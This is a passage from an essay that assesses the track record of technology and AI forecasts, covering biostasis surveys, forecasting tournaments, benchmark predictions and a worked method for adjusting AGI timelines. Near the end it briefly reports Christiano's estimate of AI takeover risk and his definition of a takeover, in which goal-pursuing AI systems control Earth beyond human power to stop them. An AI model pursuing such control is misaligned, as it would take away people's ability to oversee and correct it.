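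It is hard to tell how much a group's members defer to others. Garfinkel thought the strong reaction to Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity" was a sign of deference, because the essay offered few new arguments. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had already published hundreds of thousands of words explaining his view. Another commenter doubted that many of those who now agreed with him had read them.

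Ngo also pointed out that some people report what their own analysis suggests, while others adjust their answer towards what everyone else thinks. Readers who trust only the second group, because its answers sound more moderate, can end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others. Asking each person for both their own estimate and their adjusted one helps.

### Groups that criticise themselves

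Close circles can produce good critics. When Yudkowsky gave his dates in 1998, another Extropian, E. Shaun Russell, replied that a half-century of such progress would be welcome but was not something to gamble on, and asked for "good, hard, *tangible* evidence".

Yudkowsky answered with his list of converging trends, an argument much like Stine's in 1961. He conceded that most of the technologies were at "the vacuum-tube stage", but thought the rest was predictable. Russell had asked the right question, but it didn't make Yudkowsky more cautious. Within three years, his favoured date had moved from 27 years away to less than ten.

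Garfinkel's essay is a more recent example. He published it on a forum where many readers admired Yudkowsky. One of them was surprised that the forum's rules allowed it, but others said that banning it would do more harm. A newcomer wrote that they had been puzzled by the lack of pushback against confident predictions of doom, and had assumed that people were deferring out of reverence. So the group did tolerate criticism, but some of its members hadn't seen much of it.

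### Insiders and outsiders on biostasis

Biostasis means preserving people after legal death in the hope that future technology will revive them. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo et al., 2025), co-written by the Extropian Max More, surveyed people who work in the field. The researchers invited 46 people, whom they found through colleagues and a biostasis conference, and 22 responded.

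Outsiders have answered similar questions. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed neuroscientists, and *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), by the same researchers, surveyed American doctors. All three groups judged preservation under ideal conditions.

| Who answered | What they judged | Estimated chance |
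|---|---|---|
| 22 biostasis practitioners | Today's best methods keep the information needed for revival | 62% (average) |
| 312 neuroscientists | The brain keeps enough information to decode at least some long-term memories | 41% (median) |
| 334 American physicians | The brain keeps much of the information behind memory and personality | 25.5% (median) |

The practitioners' 62% is 100% minus their average estimate of the chance of failure, 38%. The exact gaps don't mean much, because the questions differ and some figures are averages while others are medians. But the neuroscientists were much less hopeful than the practitioners even though their question was the least demanding, since it required only some memories to survive.

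The groups were closer on the underlying science. Among practitioners, 81% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in how neurons are connected and how strongly, as did 70.5% of neuroscientists. The practitioners' greater optimism therefore seems to come mostly from what they conclude from that science.

Among the physicians, those who knew more about preservation gave it better odds, though the correlation was weak, at 0.26. Learning about it may have made them more confident, or they may have read about it because they already hoped it would work. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers could do so by briefing a random half of a group of doctors and comparing the odds the two halves give.

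The outside surveys weren't entirely independent of the field either. McKenzie works for a brain-preservation organisation, and Emil Kendziorra, who runs a biostasis company, worked on all three surveys. Only about 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists who received an invitation replied, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

The practitioners were more cautious than the public about dates. In the *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation*, the median guess was that reviving a preserved body would be possible in 40 years, and 43% of respondents said 25 years or less. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners when someone would demonstrate that a human patient can be frozen and brought back to lasting health. Only a minority gave that even odds within 25 years, though 15 of the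 19 who answered gave it even odds by 2100.

Selection may therefore have made insiders more hopeful that biostasis will work without making them expect it sooner. They also gave wide ranges. Just over half gave even odds of freezing and reviving a whole laboratory animal by 2050, but half gave 90% odds only for a date after 2100, if at all. The wait to 2100 is three times the wait to 2050, whereas the typical ratio for the RAND panels was 1.8.

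McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the practitioners have careers and money at stake, and may have given answers they thought colleagues would like. None of the forecasts can be checked yet, so the comparison shows where the groups differ but not which is right.

### When outsiders are too cautious

Outsiders can be overconfident as well. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares forecasts of how fast spending on the largest AI training run would grow. Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, used a range of 34% to 91% a year. In a tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, gave a narrower range of 6% to 11%, and the tournament's experts gave about 6% to 20%.

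The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost about $35 million in 2024, and growth of 11% would have brought that to $39 million in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million in 2023, growing at 91% a year, would have reached about $220 million by 2025. The leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run by then, so the insiders were much closer. The superforecasters' narrow range should have been a warning, despite their good record on other subjects.

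A close circle can also expect advanced AI too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when people would be able to afford the computing power that advanced AI would need. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges her premises impressively accurate but her conclusion too late by about twenty years. That verdict is provisional until such AI arrives.

### Tests for a present-day group

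These tests apply to any group with a strong view about when advanced AI will arrive, whether the group expects it in three years or not this century.

- **Look for its misses.** Find the members' older forecasts and see whether they mention the bad ones unprompted. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three organisations went back over a survey of forecasts for that year. One was the AI Futures Project, whose members are known for expecting very fast progress. For a sceptical group, look up what it said AI wouldn't be able to do by now.
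- **Ask for three dates.** Ask each member for the years by which they think advanced AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Be suspicious if the three are close together, or if a sceptic gives almost no chance to the next ten years without a very good reason.
- **Count the separate analyses.** Ask the members what convinced them and trace it back. If 30 people cite the same two reports, count two analyses, and check whether the second relied on the first.
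- **Find out who left.** Talk to well-informed people who quit the group or never joined, and ask whether the group can explain their reasons in a way that they would accept.
- **Ask who benefits.** An AI company may raise more money if investors expect advanced AI soon. A professor whose life's work is a rival approach may prefer to think that today's methods will fail.
- **Ask what should happen next year.** Yudkowsky has described his own view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". If a group expects the same next few years as its critics, its success in predicting them is no reason to prefer its view of what comes later.
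- **See what criticism changes.** Find the best objection that a member has raised, and compare the group's forecasts before and after it. If nobody has changed a date or a probability, ask what evidence would make them do so.

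## Deciding how far the old record applies to AI

Anyone who expects advanced AI within a few years has to explain why that forecast is better than the old ones for molecular assemblers and space colonies. The comparison depends heavily on the reference class, and people who disagree about AI often accept the same history but disagree about which part of it to use. Today's forecasts look bad next to earlier forecasts of thinking machines, because every forecast of human-level AI that fell due before 2020 was wrong. They look much better if the comparison is with forecasts about products that were already selling well and getting cheaper, such as computers in 1967.

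### The case for discounting AI forecasts

The argument for a sudden leap in AI resembles the argument for nanotechnology. Drexler's assembler would build more assemblers, and I. J. Good's thinking machine would design better thinking machines. In both cases, little would change until somebody built the first machine, and then change would be very rapid. If an argument like this is wrong, it can take decades to find out, because the years before the first machine could look fairly ordinary even if the argument were right.

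Some people, including Yudkowsky, made both arguments, and some early campaigners for space settlement later turned to nanotechnology or AI. If someone has predicted that three technologies in a row would remake the world, and the first two haven't, a reader should want good evidence for the third prediction.

The dates have also been wrong for a long time. Every date that Simon, Good and Yudkowsky's institute gave for such machines passed without their arrival.

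The skeptics' winning streak is weaker evidence than it seems, because we'd expect a run of missed forecasts whether a technology is still to come or will never arrive. Flying machines had a long record of failure before 1903, and so did perpetual motion machines. The misses do show that the forecasters were too sure of their dates.

Failed predictions of human extinction need extra care to interpret. If one had come true, nobody would be around to record it, so the record would contain only failures however great the danger had been. This doesn't excuse missed dates for technologies, such as Yudkowsky's date of 2010 for nanotechnology.

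The complaint about the same people is also weaker than it was 20 years ago. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came from none of these circles and spent his career assuming that machines smarter than people would be a good thing. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton now thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is closer than he ever believed.

### Asking the old questions about AI

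Assemblers and space colonies did not arrive by their forecast dates because the science was unsolved, there were too few customers, and launch prices stayed high. Stine and Kurzweil went wrong by extending curves without asking what drove them. Most, but not all, of these problems are less serious for AI.

Nobody is sure what still has to be invented before advanced AI arrives. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 people in the industry commonly said models had gaps to close before they could do real jobs, such as learning to keep learning after training or becoming a hundred times more reliable. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly another name for advanced AI.) Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, although Wiblin could see no progress on any of the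 gaps.

His best explanation is that more data and computing power made each step a little more reliable, which matters a lot in a long task. A model that gets 98% of its steps right finishes a 50-step task 36% of the time, while one that gets 99.5% right finishes it 78% of the time.

That list of missing inventions was wrong, but there may be gaps that nobody has listed. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks how long a professional would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts. By July 2026 the best models could often complete tasks of 12 to 24 hours. Wiblin points out that these tasks have clear goals, and that the professionals had never seen the code. Someone who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases.

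AI models don't always succeed by retrying a task. METR's rule of thumb is that a model that succeeds on half of a set of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. AI models still struggled to run a business, which is much messier work than fixing software.

AI differs most from nanotechnology in its funding. Assembler builders had nothing to sell along the way, whereas Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, and it was probably charging more than twice what it cost to answer each request. The industry is spending about $600 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026. Wiblin estimates that those data centres will need to bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return, and OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for just over $200 billion. The investment therefore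 depends on a forecast that sales will keep growing very fast. If they don't, companies will probably build fewer data centres, and AI progress will probably slow.

Prices are less reassuring. The cost of a given amount of computing power fell by about 30% a year for a decade, but the rent for an H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. If a forecast requires computing power to become 100 times cheaper, that would take 13 years at the old rate and would never happen if prices stayed level. Space Shuttle flights stayed expensive partly because there were too few of them, but chip rents rose for nearly the opposite reason. Demand grew faster than supply, and the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year.

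AI also has measured trends. Epoch AI's index, which combines 40 benchmarks (standard tests), rose steadily from 2022 to 2024 and has since risen two to three times as fast. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. Researchers attribute these trends chiefly to more computing power, more data and better training methods.

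Extending those trends is still risky. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's sales were growing at a rate that would multiply them by 85 in a year. To show how extreme that growth is, Wiblin mentions that at the same pace sales would equal world economic output in early 2028. That extrapolation fails in the same way as Stine's curves, because Anthropic would run out of chips, electricity and customers long before then.

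Nanotechnology is therefore a poor reference class for whether AI will keep improving over the next few years. Nobody ever sold an assembler or measured one improving. Nanotechnology is a much better match for claims that a future AI could do things no present system comes close to doing, such as redesigning itself into something vastly smarter within days. Those claims rest on argument and calculation, as Drexler's did.

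### What the enthusiasts foresaw

The old communities made some successful forecasts. In 1986 Drexler expected a worldwide hypertext system, a network of linked documents, within a decade. The web opened to the public in 1991, so his delay ratio was about 0.5.

He and his friends were less good at guessing which version would win. Mark Miller, who made forecasts alongside Drexler in *Extropy*, worked on a hypertext project called Xanadu. Its links would have worked in both directions and never broken, and authors would have earned a small payment whenever someone quoted them. The web, which had none of these features but was simple and free, won instead.

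Digital cash is a similar case. The Extropians were discussing it in the early 1990s, and Nick Szabo designed a forerunner of Bitcoin about ten years before Bitcoin appeared. Many enthusiasts hoped for private money that governments couldn't trace, but Bitcoin's record of payments is public, investigators regularly use it to trace criminals, and most owners treat Bitcoin as an investment.

The enthusiasts also worried about AI early. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine smarter than people would be useful only if it was docile enough to stay under control. Yudkowsky and a few others took up that problem around 2001, when hardly anyone in computer science thought it worth studying. In November 2026 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that we don't know how to keep superintelligence under control. The enthusiasts clearly picked an important subject, but the danger may turn out smaller than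 they feared.

Three forecasts chosen because they succeeded can't give a hit rate. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser describes his broader impression from tracking down many old predictions. He thinks futurists who respected known physics were far better at judging what would be possible than when it would arrive, and that they showed little ability to foresee the social consequences or which working inventions would sell. In his view, respectable opinion, which he calls "elite common sense", almost always massively underestimated what would become possible.

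Muehlhauser says this is only an impression and a systematic survey would be better. His handling of undecided cases is also debatable. If nobody yet knows whether a technology is possible, he looks at which way educated opinion is moving. Few intellectuals in 1955 thought human-level AI was possible, more did by 1980, and more still when he was writing, so he leans towards counting Good as right. But opinion can follow fashion. It moved towards Drexler around 2000 and then away from him, though no experiment had settled the question in between.

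One reader objected that futurists' worst failures were the inventions they never predicted, such as home computers and the web. Another pointed to a 1946 story by Murray Leinster that has networked home computers and something like a search engine. A third replied that there was so much pulp science fiction that you could find a match for almost any invention. This last point is a good reason to count only stories and essays that someone selected before looking at the outcome.

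### Forecasts that AI outran

Some recent forecasts of AI were far too cautious. In August 2021 a machine learning research group set up a contest to predict the best AI score on each of four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Forecasters gave probabilities across the full range of possible scores, and the table shows their central forecasts for the first year.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
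|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions from school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 52% by June 2025. AI nearly reached that score in ten months instead of 46, a delay ratio of about 0.2. The record score came out on the day of the deadline, so the forecasts would have looked much more accurate if the contest had closed a day earlier.

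The contest forecasters may not have tried very hard, since 60 to 70 people shared the prizes and the average payout was about $20 a question. The website also limited how wide a range they could enter. But the organisers also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that AI would score above 50.3% by 2026, and AI reached that score four years early. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) adds that the experts the contest's organiser talked to had also underestimated progress.

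The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, a tournament on threats to humanity in which 169 people took part between June and October 2022, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 38 questions that had answers by the middle of 2025, four of which were about AI benchmarks and contests. The next table, with figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities participants had given to the results AI achieved.

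| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The product of the four ratios favours the experts by a factor of about 65. That exaggerates their advantage, because the rapid improvement of language models largely caused all four results, and a forecaster who underrated that improvement would have given all four too low a probability.

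The experts may also have been more optimistic about their own fields. Climate experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

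Mathematics has produced the largest error so far. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve an unsolved maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, which would make the delay ratio roughly 0.06. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

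By October, AI had solved hundreds more open problems. Todd found few people who had predicted this. One was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who made his forecast in July 2025. Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Forecasts only a year ahead have also failed. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

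AI has probably matched the best human forecasters sooner than at least one prominent forecaster expected. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two years, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The following July, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably reached that level.

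Todd thinks many forecasts underestimated progress because it sped up in 2024 and people expected it to fall back to the old rate. His own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Some of this evidence is biased because forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone can be graded sooner if AI reaches it early, as with the maths forecast for 2054. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date, like the ones for MATH in June 2022, don't have this problem, and AI also did better than those forecasts predicted.

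A different selection of forecasts gives almost the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, and had settled only five by September 2026. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal was correct. The other four, all wrong, were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025.

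Five forecasts chosen for their prominence can't show how often forecasters are wrong, and two of the misses were close. Programmers began relying on agents at the very end of 2025, and by the middle of 2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code. This fits Todd's view that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic while almost everyone else expected progress to be too slow. His rule of thumb is that what company heads expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Hinton's miss was more serious. He said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and a decade later hospitals still employ them.

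### Whether AI forecasters take more care

Holden Karnofsky used Arb's grades for three science fiction writers' predictions to defend modern AI forecasts. He argued that the writers were guessing casually, with no probabilities and hardly any reasoning, while recent AI forecasts draw on reports that took thousands of hours, by people who had practised calibration and tried to answer objections. He concluded that if casual guesses did reasonably well, careful forecasts should do better. He added that even a hit rate as poor as Heinlein's would be reason enough to take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history.

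Luu denies that the methods are much better, arguing that the reports do what earlier futurists did and then add probabilities at the end, when the probabilities should come from understanding the subject. Luu's main example is a long report on when advanced AI would arrive, which Karnofsky relied on. The result depended mostly on how much cheaper computing power would become after 2025. The model gave a 34% chance of advanced AI this century with no improvement, and 88% with unlimited free computing power. The report projected a millionfold improvement and treated a ten-thousandfold one as conservative, but Luu found no good evidence for either. Luu would prefer an 80% estimate openly presented as a guess to one produced by a model that relies on a guess about chips.

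Luu seems right that the extra modelling added little. But Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the best-known of this kind, so far looks too late rather than too early. The method is still unreliable, because a model whose most important number is a guess can be badly wrong in either direction.

The 2022 tournament is another reason to doubt that care is enough. It had nearly everything Karnofsky asks for, including stated probabilities, exchanges of arguments and forecasters with proven records, yet those forecasters gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance. Care probably helps a little. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it didn't beat a simple trend line.

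Luu's explanation of good forecasting is more favourable to AI insiders. Luu found that the best forecasters knew their subject deeply, and recalls that in 2012 quite a few people at Google independently wanted the company to bet heavily on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. People inside the leading AI companies now have similar advantages. But inside information isn't enough. Steve Ballmer had plenty of it as head of Microsoft when he said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant share of the market.

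### Test scores and the economy

Forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting what it will do to the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", think its economic effects will take decades even if the models improve quickly. Someone has to turn each new ability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Laws and caution slow this down further in fields like medicine, where mistakes can kill people.

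Their favourite comparison is electricity. Factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained very little. The big gains came about 40 years later, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

The evidence so far is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI agents can now work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with almost no help. But most forecasters expected no large effect on total output or employment by autumn 2026, and Todd found that they were right. People were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected but still a small share.

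Sales of AI have grown much faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have sales of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the AI 2027 scenario, which many people considered wildly aggressive, had the largest AI company selling $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was selling about $65 billion. AI could still be having only a small effect on the economy, because $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output.

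Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 compares the two kinds of forecast directly. The 421 people surveyed were mostly followers of an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
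| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly sales of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark scores fairly well, doing worst on Cybench. They were off by a factor of two on sales and a factor of three on public concern, with one forecast too high and the other too low. Real-world effects seem harder to forecast than benchmark scores, likely in part because there is less data on them to extrapolate from, but they don't always arrive more slowly than forecasters expect.

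In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, and a 35% chance that it will be comparable to the invention of agriculture or something bigger. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures, while the general public expected less.

### Where the dates stand in late 2026

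The same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked whether most of the panel would agree by 2100 that an AI system meeting a very demanding standard existed. The system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks in that job. It also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

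The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen this century. Assuming it does, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its assumption that the milestone comes this century. If the milestone has an 80% chance of coming this century, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. On a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

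The panel may be too cautious again. At the start of the survey, the best model could do 90-minute software tasks with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a length of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. In October, Todd thought the length was on track to reach six hours by the end of 2026. If it does, and if it keeps doubling every four months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

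Other forecasters give earlier dates, and the difference depends more on whom you ask than on how you define the milestone. Half of the people in Epoch AI's survey expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, an even harder test than the panel's. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) focuses on an earlier step, when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, and moves the project's dates slightly earlier.

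These forecasters tend to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of well-known forecasters and shows that only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. They were reacting to the same news, so their agreement shouldn't count as many separate pieces of evidence.

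In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

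A few days later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He put the odds of superintelligence arriving in that time at roughly one in three if AI companies don't slow down. One of his reasons was that AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He gave no figure for three years, but a constant 10% a year would give a three-year risk of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

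Christiano and the panel disagree by more than their different definitions can explain. Superintelligence would presumably meet the panel's standard for ability, and the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of reaching that standard by 2039. The panel answered before the summer's mathematical results, which may account for some of the difference. Christiano does not always expect AI advances too soon, since he had thought the Olympiad gold medal unlikely.

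By November 2027, forecasters should be able to grade his forecast of superintelligence, if someone writes down now what would count as superintelligence. The forecast is void if the industry slows down first. A year without a takeover would be very little evidence about his 10% estimate, since he thinks a takeover probably won't happen.

In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no connection with their views on the risks by 2100, so it gives us little help in deciding whom to believe about the longer term. The next large batch of the tournament's questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

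## Adjusting the date of an AI forecast

A forecaster who thinks the old forecasts hold a lesson for AI still has to decide how many years to move the date. It is better to write the forecast as probabilities, say which past errors it should allow for, and recalculate. Adding "a few years to be safe" hides the reasoning, so nobody can check it later.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. At the end of 2026, a forecaster gives even odds that advanced AI will arrive by the end of 2032, so her median wait is six years. She describes her uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This suits waiting times because they can't be negative, and because people tend to misjudge them by a factor (such as twice as long) more than by a fixed number of years.

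Her spread is 0.7, which is the standard deviation of that bell curve. Since e<sup>0.7</sup> is about 2, she thinks there is roughly a two in three chance that the wait will be between half and twice her median, or three to 12 years. Her chance of arrival within t years is:

P(t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / s)

Here m is the median wait, s is the spread, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, which any spreadsheet can calculate. For ten years, ln(10/6) is 0.51, and dividing by 0.7 gives 0.73. About 77% of the curve lies below that point, so her forecast is a 77% chance within ten years. The same calculation gives 40% within five years and 96% within 20.

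She then reads that forecasters of new technology have often been too early, so she averages her forecast with a version in which the wait is twice as long. The longer version has a median of 12 years and an 11% chance within five years. The average has about a 25% chance within five years, 58% within ten and 86% within 20.

A colleague points out that many recent AI forecasts were too late. She tries again, with a quarter of the weight on half the wait, half on her original forecast and a quarter on twice the wait:

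P(t) = ¼ Φ(ln(t/3) / 0.7) + ½ Φ(ln(t/6) / 0.7) + ¼ Φ(ln(t/12) / 0.7)

This gives about 42%, 72% and 92%. The five-year figure is slightly higher than her original one because halving the wait adds 37 percentage points, while doubling it removes only 29. Her median is still six years. She has only widened her range, by about as much as if she had raised the spread from 0.7 to 0.85.

### Why the choice of past record matters so much

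The forecaster's original view was the same each time, but the five-year figure rose from 25% to 42% because she changed her mind about which past forecasts hers resembled.

If a forecaster compares her AI forecast with RAND's forecasts from 1964, doubling the predicted wait looks sensible, because the median event in a small sample of those took at least 2.1 times as long as predicted. In Mullins's larger collection, events came early about as often as late, which favours allowing for both errors. If she looks only at recent forecasts of AI test scores, she might put half the weight on half the predicted wait and none on a wait longer than predicted.

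The spread matters too, and 0.7 implies fairly high confidence. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), by Toby Ord, describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can match the best human experts in almost any intellectual work. His median is 2030, with a 10% chance that it happens within about a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. A lognormal curve would need a spread between 1.1 and 1.4 to match those odds, depending on which tail you fit. The last row of the table shows the original forecast with a spread of 1.2.

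| Version | Within 5 years | Within 10 | Within 20 | Middle 80% of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 40% | 77% | 96% | 2.4 to 15 years |
| Half the weight on twice the wait | 25% | 58% | 86% | 3 to 23 years |
| Errors both ways | 42% | 72% | 92% | 2 to 18 years |
| Half the weight on half the wait | 58% | 86% | 98% | 1.6 to 12 years |
| Original median, spread of 1.2 | 44% | 66% | 84% | 1.3 to 28 years |

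A forecaster cannot calculate which of these rows to use. Allowing for errors in both directions seems a reasonable default if she finds each record partly relevant, but she still has to judge how much weight to give each one. She should publish those weights with the result, so that a reader who trusts a different record can redo the calculation.

### How the definition moves the date

Suppose the forecaster's dates are for the first system with the necessary abilities, which may exist only inside the company that built it. A reader wants to know when such systems will be in wide use, and expects that to happen three years later. The chance of wide use within five years is then the chance that the first system exists within two, which is 10% if the forecast allows for errors in both directions. The ten-year figure falls from 72% to 57%. Changing the definition lowers the five-year figure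 about as much as switching from the table's most optimistic record to its most pessimistic.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three events that people often treat as one: a capability first existing, organisations using it, and society changing as a result. They point out that someone who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

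Small differences in wording can matter even more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Much of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from how respondents reacted to the wording. The later date was also unstable. It had been 2164 in the previous year's survey.

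Forecasting sites have the opposite problem, because they need criteria that somebody can check, and these usually describe a narrower and easier target. In early 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI at about 2033, but the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

A vague definition also makes it hard for a forecaster to tell whether the event has already happened. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in Nature that argued the best AI of the time already counted as AGI. He would set a slightly higher standard but thinks the point is debatable.

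### When years pass without the event

If advanced AI hasn't arrived after a years, its chance of arriving in the next t years is:

(P(a + t) − P(a)) / (1 − P(a))

In the version that allows for errors both ways, if five years pass without the event, the chance that it happens in the following five is (72 − 42) / (100 − 42), or 52%. The weights change as well, because the event had a 77% chance of happening by then in the version with half the wait, but only an 11% chance in the version with twice the wait. A forecaster can update the weights by multiplying each one by its version's probability of no arrival in those five years, then rescaling them to add up to 100%.

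| Years without the event | Weight on half, original and twice the wait | Chance in the next 5 years | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 42% | 6.0 years |
| 5 | 10%, 52%, 38% | 52% | 4.7 years |
| 10 | 4%, 42%, 54% | 48% | 5.3 years |

Over the first five years, the median date moves back from the end of 2032 to the summer of 2036. This delay is less than four years, so the event still gets closer. Over the next five years, the median date moves back by more than five years, because most of the probability has shifted to the longest wait. The forecaster could have published the whole table in 2026, so neither change means that she is making excuses.

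Her forecast gave practically no chance of arrival in the first three months, so three months without advanced AI should leave it where it was. Any large change over such a short time has to come from other evidence. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that its maker would choose over all its human programmers moved in three months from late 2029 to mid-2028.

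The table leaves out evidence about how much AI has progressed. Five years in which AI barely improved and five in which it came very close to the event would both count as five years without it, though they should lead to very different forecasts.

### Starting from how long people have tried

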